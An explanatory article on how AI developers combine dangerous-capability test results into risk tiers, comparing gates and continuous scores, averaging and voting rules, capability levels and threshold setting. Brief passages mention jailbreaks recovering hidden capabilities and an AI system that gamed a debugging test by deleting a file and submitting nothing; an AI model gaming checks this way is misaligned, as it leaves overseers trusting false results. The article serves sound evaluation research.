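# Gates or Scores: How Dangerous-Capability Test Results Are Combined into Risk Ratings for AI Models

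## What is the choice between a gate and a score?

Companies that build large AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could make severe harm easier to cause, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks without a human operator. A developer runs many of these tests on each new model and must then use the results to decide on safeguards. It can treat a result as a gate, where it matters only whether the result is above or below a fixed level, or as a score on a continuous scale, where every increase or decrease changes the rating.

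Suppose a developer tests three successive models on 100 hacking exercises, and they solve 41, 58 and 61 of them. The developer sets a gate at 60, so it sells the first two models to anybody and the third only to customers whose identity it has checked. Another developer gets the same results but uses them as a score, with staff reviewing 41 percent of suspicious sessions for the first model, 58 percent for the second and 61 percent for the third. The first developer therefore changed nothing after a gain of 17 exercises but restricted sales after a gain of three. Whether either developer acted sensibly depends on whether a model becomes much more useful to a criminal somewhere near 60, and on whether the exercises are precise enough to distinguish a result of 58 from one of 61.

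### What the tests measure

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between a model having a dangerous capability and having a propensity to use its capabilities for harm. It calls tests of propensity alignment evaluations. Testing safeguards is a separate task. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind uses capability evaluations to determine whether safeguards against misuse are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would, to determine whether they suffice.

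The distinction determines how to read a low result. A model that refuses every question in a virology test scores zero, but it may still know the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes it as good practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) to keep a version of the model with fewer safety restrictions only for testing. Even a poorly funded attacker can recover capabilities that safety training hides by using jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) or a little further training.

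Developers choose their tests using a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of actor could use a model's help to cause severe harm. They start with a broad domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and work with specialists to develop specific scenarios. If the specialists believe that novices would fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, then that skill is a bottleneck, and the developer tests whether the model can make up for its absence. Choosing the wrong bottleneck makes the later results unreliable, since a model may fail the test and still be very useful to an attacker.

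Even with its refusals removed, a model may perform below its full ability in a test. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra computation or training to bring out that ability. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. Earlier tests would have underestimated its ability. Unless the test questions leaked into the training data, a result is therefore better read as a lower bound on ability than as a measurement of it. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort a realistic adversary would make, and to allow for techniques that appear after release.

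No single test covers a threat model, so developers judge each capability or risk domain with a set of evaluations, called a battery. A battery may include question sets that a computer grades in hours, attacks by expert red teams, and studies of uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Uplift studies take longer and cost more, but they measure something closer to the actual harm.

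The developer uses the battery's results to assign the model to a risk tier, a named class with its own required safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models in its High tier, and during development as well for models in its Critical tier. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI placed a model in the Critical tier for cybersecurity for the first time.

The boundary of such a tier is normally a capability threshold, a level of ability that the company describes in words. To connect these descriptions to numerical test results, Shah and colleagues map each threshold to a measurable score on a suite of tasks. An indicative threshold is a numerical cut-off on one test, used as evidence that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An alert threshold is a lower cut-off that a model reaches earlier, which gives the developer time to prepare. A risk threshold,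 unlike the other three, limits the probability and severity of harm, as aviation regulators do when they fix an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Four levels of combination

Testers combine results four times between a model's first attempt at a task and a decision about its release. Each time, they need an aggregation rule, which turns several results into one and can work as a gate or as a score. The table gives an invented example of a gate and a score at each level.

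| What the tester combines | As a gate | As a score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at a task into a task result | The model passes if at least one attempt in ten succeeds | The result is the share of attempts that succeed |
| Tasks into a benchmark score | The model passes if it solves every task on a list of essential ones | The result is the share of tasks solved |
| Benchmarks into a verdict on a domain | The domain enters a higher tier once the model reaches the cut-off on every benchmark | The domain's rating is the average of the benchmarks |
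| Domains into a verdict on the model | The company withholds the model if any domain is in the top tier | The model's rating is the sum of the domain ratings |

The choice at the bottom of the table, how to combine repeated attempts into a task result, can matter more than all the others. A model might attempt each of a benchmark's twenty tasks ten times and succeed exactly once on each. If one success is enough to pass a task, the model scores 100 percent. If the task result is the share of successful attempts, it scores 10 percent on the same two hundred attempts. The first method suits a threat model in which the attacker can easily try again and can see when an attempt has worked, as with much password guessing. The second fits better when the attacker gets one chance and a failure exposes them. A reader who learns only that a model "scored 100 percent" cannot tell which of these threats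 the tester had in mind.

A single system can therefore contain both scores and gates. Shah and colleagues describe one that applies a threshold to a continuous result on a suite of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice also includes both. In a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough to release, and consistently lower scores can be enough to reach the same judgment about the new model. A bottleneck assessment works as a gate. If the model lacks a skill without which the attack fails, the developer may conclude that the risk is low, however well the model does at everything else. Scores can also help a developer decide when a gate needs attention. The Forum notes that a small rise in benchmark results may be important close to a threshold, but that a modest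 rise far below it may call for no deeper inquiry, because even a large measurement error would not bring the model near the threshold.

The third level, the verdict on a domain, often has no formula. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations and expert assessments. Less than four weeks later, with more evidence and further tests, it judged that Astra met the threshold. Both times, people weighed evidence to decide where Astra stood relative to a gate, and nobody outside OpenAI could have recomputed the verdict from the test results.

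OpenAI's history provides an example at the fourth level. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", which was a gate on the model as a whole. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that gate with a willingness to release high-risk models once it had taken suitable steps to reduce the danger. It also cut its risk levels from four to two, High and Critical, each with its own operational commitments. Readers could therefore no longer see a model rise from Low to Medium, because the new system doesn't distinguish between models below High.

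### How capability thresholds became common

The 2023 proposal by Shevlane and colleagues included elements of both a gate and a score. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, and wanted worrying results to delay or halt training and to restrict release. They suggested a gate, under which a model would be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. But they also asked for tests with a wide range of difficulty and, where practical, a quantitative score, so that researchers could follow progress towards "possible danger thresholds", though they did not say where those thresholds should be. The first company frameworks came within months and tied safeguards to levels of capability. The AI developer Anthropic published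 its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18.

Google DeepMind's was the third of only three detailed policies that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, could compare in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By then, sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to evaluate their models for severe risks. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements* covers twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in the policies of nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA have none. Cohere and NVIDIA put more weight on risks specific to a domain of use, and NVIDIA's risk categories depend on a model's intended use and level of autonomy as well as its capabilities.

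Nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which makes them the standard device, but that count somewhat overstates the field's rigour. METR finds a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities in only seven policies; Magic and xAI have thresholds without one. Without that commitment, a model can stay under a threshold because its testers didn't try hard enough. xAI's policy is also odd because both of the numerical cut-offs that METR quotes from it concern behaviour. One requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, which a model with an expert's knowledge of pathogens would satisfy by refusing to answer. The other requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test of lying under pressure.

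METR's count is also becoming outdated. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) still cited it in July 2026 in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but they point out that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, has no threshold for cyber capabilities. The version METR used had listed cyber capabilities as a matter to be decided later. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced a revised framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and in April 2026 added a new kind of level, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026.

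The nine thresholds also don't all mean the same thing. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model could reach OpenAI's High level for cyber capabilities without reaching Google DeepMind's level, because OpenAI defines its level by what the model can do and Google DeepMind by the additional harm one should expect. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by an advocacy group, reports that five of them have fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. Explicit quantitative thresholds for risk are even rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that company frameworks typically contain none, whereas aviation and nuclear power use them.

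Capability thresholds are popular for a practical reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents them as a compromise between training computation, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and the probability of a catastrophe, which would be more useful to know but cannot yet be estimated well. Legislators have since adopted capability thresholds too. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules.

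A recent proposal would base a series of gates on a continuous score. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, of November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they want developers to agree on benchmarks that combine other tests with perplexity, which shows how well a model can guess the next word or part of a word in a text. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether it could reliably monitor the model. Developers can track perplexity throughout training, before most other tests are informative. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity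 values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements that come from reasoning in steps, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The figures OpenAI has published for its own models come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

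## What does each way of combining results assume?

A hypothetical attack requires three skills: finding a flaw in a program, writing code that exploits it, and spreading to other computers on the network. Each skill has its own test, scored out of 100 with a cut-off of 60. Model A scores 95, 90 and 25, and Model B scores 70 on all three. Depending on how the scores are combined, the two models get the same risk rating, A gets a higher rating than B, or only B is rated dangerous.

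The table shows seven rules applied to these results. In the formulas, x₁ to xₙ are the results on n tests, w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to 1, and c₁ to cₙ are the cut-offs. The last column refers to kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, as ranks do. An interval scale also has a fixed unit, like degrees Celsius, and a ratio scale also has a true zero, like kilograms.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B | Can a strength offset a weakness? | Scale needed |
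|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 70 | 70 | Yes, fully | Interval, with the same unit on every test |
| Weighted sum (here with weights ¼, ¼, ½) | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ | 58.75 | 70 | Yes, at rates that the weights fix | Interval, with the same unit on every test |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 59.8 | 70 | Partly | Ratio, with every result above zero |
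| Minimum | the lowest of x₁ … xₙ | 25 | 70 | No | Ordinal, with one order across all tests |
| Maximum | the highest of x₁ … xₙ | 95 | 70 | Yes, only the best result counts | Ordinal, with one order across all tests |
| All must pass | xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every test i | Fails | Passes | No | Ordinal, each test on its own |
| At least k of n must pass (here 2 of 3) | xᵢ ≥ cᵢ for at least k tests | Passes | Passes | A pass offsets a fail, whatever the margins | Ordinal, each test on its own |

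When all tests share a scale and a cut-off, each gate at the bottom of the table applies that cut-off to one of the scores above it. "All must pass" means that the minimum is at least 60, and "at least one must pass" means that the maximum is at least 60. "At least k of n" means that the k-th highest result is at least 60. Model A passes the "at least two of three" gate because its second-highest result is 90.

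### When strength on one test makes up for weakness on another

Examiners use the same two families of rule. A school that promotes pupils on their average mark uses a compensatory rule, so a pupil who is strong in history can get through with poor mathematics. A driving licence usually depends on a conjunctive rule, since no mark on the theory test makes up for failing the road test. A conjunctive rule makes an examination stricter because it gives candidates more ways to fail. It makes dangerous-capability testing more lenient, because the more tests a model has to pass before safeguards apply, the more likely it is to stay below the gate.

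The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses compensation in indices that merge several statistics into one number. It compares a country that has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with a country that has 6 on each. Their arithmetic means are equal, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. With the geometric mean, one extra unit on the second indicator raises the uneven country's index by 19 percent and the even country's by 4 percent, so a country gains more by improving a weak indicator.

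The handbook describes the geometric mean as an in-between solution, but high scores can still offset a low one. If Model A's highest score rose from 95 to 96, its geometric mean would be exactly 60, and it would reach the cut-off while still scoring 25 on spreading through a network.

The geometric mean follows from the threat model if each score is the percentage chance of completing a step, the attack needs every step, and success on one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the whole attack is then the product of the three scores, which is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.25, or about 21 percent, for Model A and about 34 percent for Model B. The geometric mean is the cube root of this product, so it ranks the models in the same order. Under these assumptions, the conjunctive gate exaggerates the difference between the models. A fails the gate and B passes it, but an attacker who can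 start again after each failure would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 91 percent of the time with A and 98 percent with B.

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks solved, which isn't the same as the chance of success on each task. A model that solves 25 percent of network exercises may have a one in four chance against any network, or it may always get through the easiest quarter of networks and fail against the rest no matter how many times it tries.

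The conjunctive verdict on Model A also assumes that nobody else supplies the missing skill. A criminal who already knows how to spread through a network needs help only with the other two steps, and A is better than B at both. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about scoring a single task. On a pass-or-fail test, a model that simulates 90 percent of a process correctly but gets the last step wrong scores zero. The paper describes a hacking benchmark by Zhang and colleagues that reports two figures. The first counts only tasks the model completes in full, which suits a threat model of AI acting alone. The second is the average success rate on the sub-tasks, which suits a threat model in which the AI helps a human attacker with particular steps.

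Weights do not solve the problem, because in an average they set how many points on one skill make up for a point lost on another. If a tester gives the third skill half the weight because the attack is impossible without it, two points on the first skill can still make up for one point lost on the third. If the tester had instead given the first skill half the weight, Model A would score 76.25 and overtake B. The OECD gives the example of an index of countries' technological achievement, where equal weights imply that a 2 percent rise in electricity consumption makes up for a 2 percent fall in patents. It concludes that anyone who wants the weights to express importance needs a rule that does not allow such compensation.

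Equal weights can still let one kind of evidence dominate. In a biology battery with six question sets and one laboratory study, the question sets, which test knowledge of the literature, make up six sevenths of the average, even though nobody chose that weight. The handbook also warns of double counting when two indicators move together. In an index of electronic business, for instance, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The handbook doesn't recommend simply dropping one of such a pair, since the two may still measure different things.

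Averaging also assumes that the value of a gain on one test does not depend on the results of the others. The handbook gives air pollution as a counterexample, since sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and ozone together harm plants substantially more than the sum of their separate effects. The capabilities used in an attack often interact in the same way. Skill in exploiting flaws is of little use to an attacker until they have a flaw to exploit.

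### What the numbers have to mean

Averaging ranks is a mistake because the size of the steps between them is arbitrary. Two tests might sort models into levels 1, 2 and 3. Model C reaches level 1 on one test and level 3 on the other, while Model D reaches level 2 on both, so each averages 2. If the tester renames the top level 10, the order on both tests stays the same, but Model C's average rises to 5.5 while Model D's stays at 2. Averaging verdicts such as Low, Medium and High has the same problem.

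When results are combined by ranking models against each other, removing one model can also change the order of the rest. The OECD illustrates this with countries, but the same applies to AI models. Suppose seven tests each rank four models, giving three points for first place, two for second and one for third, and the totals are 13, 12, 11 and 6. If the tester removes the model with 6 points and awards two points for first place and one for second, the other three models now have 6, 7 and 8 points respectively. Their order has reversed, although no test result has changed.

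Comparing the models two at a time avoids the arithmetic but can produce a circular ranking. If three tests rank Models C, D and E in the orders C-D-E, E-C-D and D-E-C, then C beats D on two tests, D beats E on two, and E beats C on two. A developer who wants to show that a new model is weaker than an old one can safely rely on such comparisons only when they nearly all agree.

The geometric mean needs a scale on which zero means no skill, and many tests lack one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that random guessing earns about 25 percent on multiple-choice questions with four options. If the test of Model A's third skill had that format, the model's score of 25 would be no better than guessing. Correcting for guessing would lower that score to zero, and the geometric mean would drop from 59.8 to zero. The minimum and maximum don't need units,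 but they need a way to rank scores from different tests. A tester has to know whether 40 on one test is worse than 55 on another before calling either the lowest.

Gates require the least of the data. Each test only has to separate results above its cut-off from those below, so a tester can combine a percentage, a time in hours and an expert panel's opinion without converting them to a common scale. However, the tester loses information about how far each result is from its cut-off. The handbook describes an index that counts how many of a country's indicators are clearly above the average. If the cut-off is 20 percent above average, a country that exceeds the average by 25 percent on an indicator gets the same credit as one that exceeds it by 30 percent.

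The way results are combined can change the outcome substantially. When the OECD ranked 23 countries on technology, using equal weights both times, South Korea came fifth under the arithmetic mean and sixteenth under the geometric mean.

### Votes between tests

In the example of Models A and B, each test measures a different skill. Testers may also run several tests of the same ability, because any one could be wrong, and combine the results by vote, as OpenAI has done. The concern is then how often the vote gives the wrong result.

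Suppose four tests measure the same dangerous ability, and each flags a model that reaches its cut-off. Each test misses a dangerous model 10 percent of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. If the rule requires all four tests to flag the model, it catches a dangerous model with probability 0.9⁴, or 65.6 percent, and misses it 34.4 percent of the time. If three are enough, the rule also catches a dangerous model when exactly one test misses it. The probability of that is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2 percent, so the rule catches 94.8 percent of dangerous models and misses 5.2 percent. If one is enough, the rule misses a dangerous model only when all four tests miss it, which has probability 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent.

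In general, for n tests that each miss with probability m, a rule that needs k of them to fire misses with this probability, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j tests out of n:

P(miss) = the sum, for j from n − k + 1 to n, of C(n, j) × mʲ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ʲ

The effect on false alarms is the reverse. If each test also flags 10 percent of harmless models, requiring all four tests to flag a model produces false alarms for 0.01 percent of harmless models, while accepting a flag from any one test produces them for 34.4 percent.

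| Tests that must fire | Misses a dangerous model | False alarm on a harmless model | Misses when half of each test's errors have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 34.4% | 0.01% | 23.5% |
| Three of four | 5.2% | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Two of four | 0.4% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 34.4% | 5.0% |

If ten of 200 models were dangerous, requiring all four tests to flag a model before restricting it would miss three or four dangerous models and restrict almost no harmless ones. Requiring only one flag would catch all ten but also restrict about 65 harmless models. Requiring three would miss an average of 0.5 dangerous models and restrict fewer than one harmless model. A developer who considers a miss many times worse than a false alarm would still have reason to prefer requiring only two.

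The figures are much too optimistic, though, because they assume that errors are independent. The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the OECD lists his assumptions, including that voters do not influence each other and are all equally competent. The OECD says the first assumption always holds for a composite indicator, because the indicators are supposed not to duplicate one another. That is hard to reconcile with its remark in an earlier chapter that different measures of the same thing will almost always have some positive correlation.

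Tests of AI models share many causes of error. If the testers elicit the model's capabilities poorly, or leave some of its refusals in place, all four tests may miss a dangerous capability. Leaked answers can instead cause false positives. Gekker and colleagues cite a case in which a model produced the hidden text that solved a hacking exercise without interacting with the test environment, evidently because the exercise was in its training data. A whole battery of exercises from old public competitions could give false positives for the same reason.

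The table's last column shows what happens if, 5 percent of the time, a mistake by the testers makes all four tests miss, and otherwise each test errs independently, just often enough to keep its overall miss rate at 10 percent. A rule that rates a model dangerous when any one test flags it now misses 5 percent of dangerous models, five hundred times as many as before. A rule that requires all four tests to flag the model misses 23.5 percent, down from 34.4, because more of the misses fall on the same models. If the tests always erred together, every rule would miss 10 percent, so the other three tests would add nothing to the first.

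Gekker and colleagues advise testers to let the tests in a battery overlap, so that a lucky or unlucky result on one test doesn't mislead anyone. Overlap protects against luck, but not against a cause of error that the tests share. To guard against that, testers need methods that fail for different reasons, such as a question set, an expert red team and a study with human participants.

### "And" within a route, "or" between routes

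Attackers can often reach the same goal in several ways, and each way needs several skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes a method for this situation in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. The method first turns the results for each capability into a level and then compares the levels with what a threat requires.

To find a model's level, testers prepare several tasks at each of several difficulties and run every task more than once. They then plot the success rate against difficulty. The curve typically starts near 100 percent, falls through a middle range and ends near zero. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a success rate the testers chose in advance, such as 10 percent. Irregular concedes that reducing the curve to one level discards information, but argues that decision-makers often need a single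 number.

The success rate required for a model to count as reaching a difficulty level can decide which of two models ranks higher. In an invented example, Model P succeeds on 98, 90, 55, 12 and 2 percent of attempts at difficulties 1 to 5, and Model Q on 80, 60, 40, 25 and 8 percent. At a required success rate of 50 percent, P reaches about level 3.1 and Q level 2.5. At 10 percent, P reaches level 4.2 and Q about 4.9. Model P is more useful to an attacker who needs reliable help with moderately hard work, while Q is more useful to one who can tolerate many failures on something harder.

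Irregular then describes each threat as a list of routes, and each route as a set of minimum levels. The model poses the threat if it meets any one set in full:

The threat is enabled if there is a route r such that L(s) ≥ M(r, s) for every skill s on that route

Here L(s) is the model's level in skill s, and M(r, s) is the minimum level that route r requires in that skill. Irregular gives the example of an AI agent that attacks a large corporate network by itself. A model that can only write deceptive emails to chosen victims does not pose this threat, but the risk rises sharply if it also has basic knowledge of exploiting flaws and moving through a network.

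In an invented example, one route requires level 3 in writing deceptive emails, level 3 in exploiting flaws and level 4 in moving through the network. A second route requires no emails, but it requires level 5 in exploiting flaws and level 3 in moving through the network. A model at level 5 in emails, level 4 in exploiting flaws and level 3 in moving through the network can complete neither route. Getting better at emails would not change that, but one more level in either of the other skills would let it complete a route.

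The same structure can yield a score. For each route, the tester subtracts the required minimum from the model's result on each capability and keeps the smallest difference, which is negative if the model falls short. This step replaces the "and" in the gate. The tester then replaces the "or" by taking the largest of these figures across all routes. The model above scores −1, and the threat is enabled once the score reaches zero. A developer can therefore track how close a model is to the gate without letting good emails make up for an inability to move through a network.

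This method assumes that the list of routes is complete and that each route's requirements and minimums are right. Overlooking a route or including a needless requirement can make the model look safer than it is, as choosing the wrong bottleneck can, while setting a minimum too low makes it look more dangerous. Testing the model more does not correct any of these mistakes.

The right success rate depends on whether the attacker can try again, as it does with repeated attempts at a single task. If a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding at each of three necessary steps, and any failure ends the attack, it completes the route once in a thousand attempts on average. If the attacker can repeat each step until it works, completing all three takes about thirty tries in total on average.

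Finally, the method assumes that difficulty, the plot's horizontal axis, can be measured. Gekker and colleagues, who worked at the same company when it was called Pattern Labs, explain why this is hard. Zhang and colleagues used the time the first human team took to solve each exercise, which predicted difficulty well within their own set. But some cryptography exercises take long only because a computer has to try a great many keys. A model may also find an easier solution than the designers intended. In one debugging test, the score depended on matching a certain file's contents, and an AI system got a nearly perfect score by deleting the file and submitting nothing.

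### One ability from many tests

All the rules so far need results from every test for every model, but in practice most of these results are missing. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, can still place models on one scale. *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains that these methods let examiners compare students who sat exams of unequal difficulty. Epoch AI uses them for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*.

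Ho and colleagues published the underlying model in 2025. It gives each AI model m one capability, C(m), and each benchmark b a difficulty, D(b), and a slope, α(b). The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α(b) × [C(m) − D(b)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50 percent. A steep slope means the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty, so a small gain in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.2 and slope 3, the formula predicts scores of about 14 percent for GPT-4 and 79 percent for GPT-5.

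The researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from them. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer starts with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because too little connects them to the rest.

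The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, because shifting or stretching all the values together leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving an old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI treats the result as an interval scale, on which a ten-point difference should mean the same anywhere. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15 percent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

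Some doubt even that the intervals are equal. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from the effective altruism community, argues that every available measure tracks something related to capability but distinct from it, so equal steps in the measure need not be equal steps in capability. Epoch AI partly agrees, saying that other things people care about need not be linear in the index. A developer cannot tell from the number of points gained whether a model has become twice as useful to an attacker.

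The index is a compensatory rule, although its weights are hard to see. A benchmark influences the estimate most when the model scores near 50 percent on it, where a small gain in capability moves the predicted score about 25 times as much as it does at 99 percent. Saturated benchmarks therefore have little effect on the estimate, which is an advantage over a plain average. Ho and colleagues suspect that they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models still score close to zero on them. A low score on a very hard test of a dangerous skill is therefore weak evidence of how far the model is from acquiring that skill.

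If the three tests had the same difficulty and slope, the method would give Models A and B the same ability, because high scores compensate for a low one. For scores of 95, 90 and 25, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 70. The missing skill would show up only as a prediction error, with the third score 45 points lower than predicted.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they assumed one for simplicity. The assumption works reasonably well for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the predictions accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on average. The errors follow a pattern, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash doing worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted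 and several Claude models did worse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the single capability with four, partly because some tasks that are trivial for people are hard for AI models.

For dangerous capabilities, the choice of benchmarks matters even more than the number of axes. Epoch AI says a highly specialised model may get a low index value and still be very capable in its own field. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. A model can therefore become much better at hacking while its general index value hardly changes, unless it also improves at skills that hacking shares with other work, such as programming.

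Even the narrower number leaves out part of what an attacker has to do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) applied an early version of the Cyber ECI, with about fifteen benchmarks, to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. It put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months. Most of the benchmarks measured how well a model exploits flaws, but an attacker also has to find them. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. The companies reported far more flaws after they got the model, but they were also spending far more on the search, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise was due to the model's skill.

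## Where do the boundaries between risk tiers come from?

A developer needs a boundary to compare its test results with, whichever rule it uses to combine them. Developers set most of these boundaries by starting with a harm and asking what someone would need to cause it, and which of those things most attackers lack. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model could supply what they lack.

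### From a harm to a threshold

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as people with low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact. It then describes threat scenarios, which are ways of reaching an outcome. In one scenario for this outcome, a small group gains enough scientific ability to complete complex laboratory work. For each scenario, the framework gives examples of abilities that would let a model help, such as doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Meta then tests how much a model could contribute to the scenario.

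Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it meets four criteria: Meta can trace a plausible path to it, its effects would be catastrophic, nobody can bring it about today without general-purpose AI, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists nearly the same criteria and also requires that the risk be measurable. An outcome must meet every criterion on a company's list, so both frameworks exclude a harm that builds up slowly and can be undone, however large it becomes. When OpenAI announced its criteria in April 2025, it also moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other policies. Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, although it calls the threshold exploratory. An extremely persuasive model could therefore reach a risk tier at Google, but OpenAI's framework has no tier for persuasion.

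The bottleneck depends on who the attacker is. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno compares an attacker's resources to a ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a lone novice has very few. A model adds rungs for both, so the same model may bring the laboratory within reach of a weapon while the novice remains far from one.

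Two results that Musheno cites show how the choice of bottleneck can change a developer's conclusion about a model. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. A developer who thinks attackers mainly lack written instructions would conclude from the study that a model can remove the bottleneck, while one who thinks they mainly lack laboratory skills would find no such evidence in the trial.

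The threat model identifies the attacker and the task, but not how much help from the AI model is too much. Developers usually describe that limit with a word such as "meaningful", "significant" or "substantial". Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, an Apollo Research paper, that observers could reasonably disagree about what OpenAI meant in 2023 by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons.

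### A limit on risk or a limit on ability?

A developer could instead start from a numerical limit on risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies decide how much risk they will accept and use that limit to help set their capability thresholds. Regulators of other industries publish such limits. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

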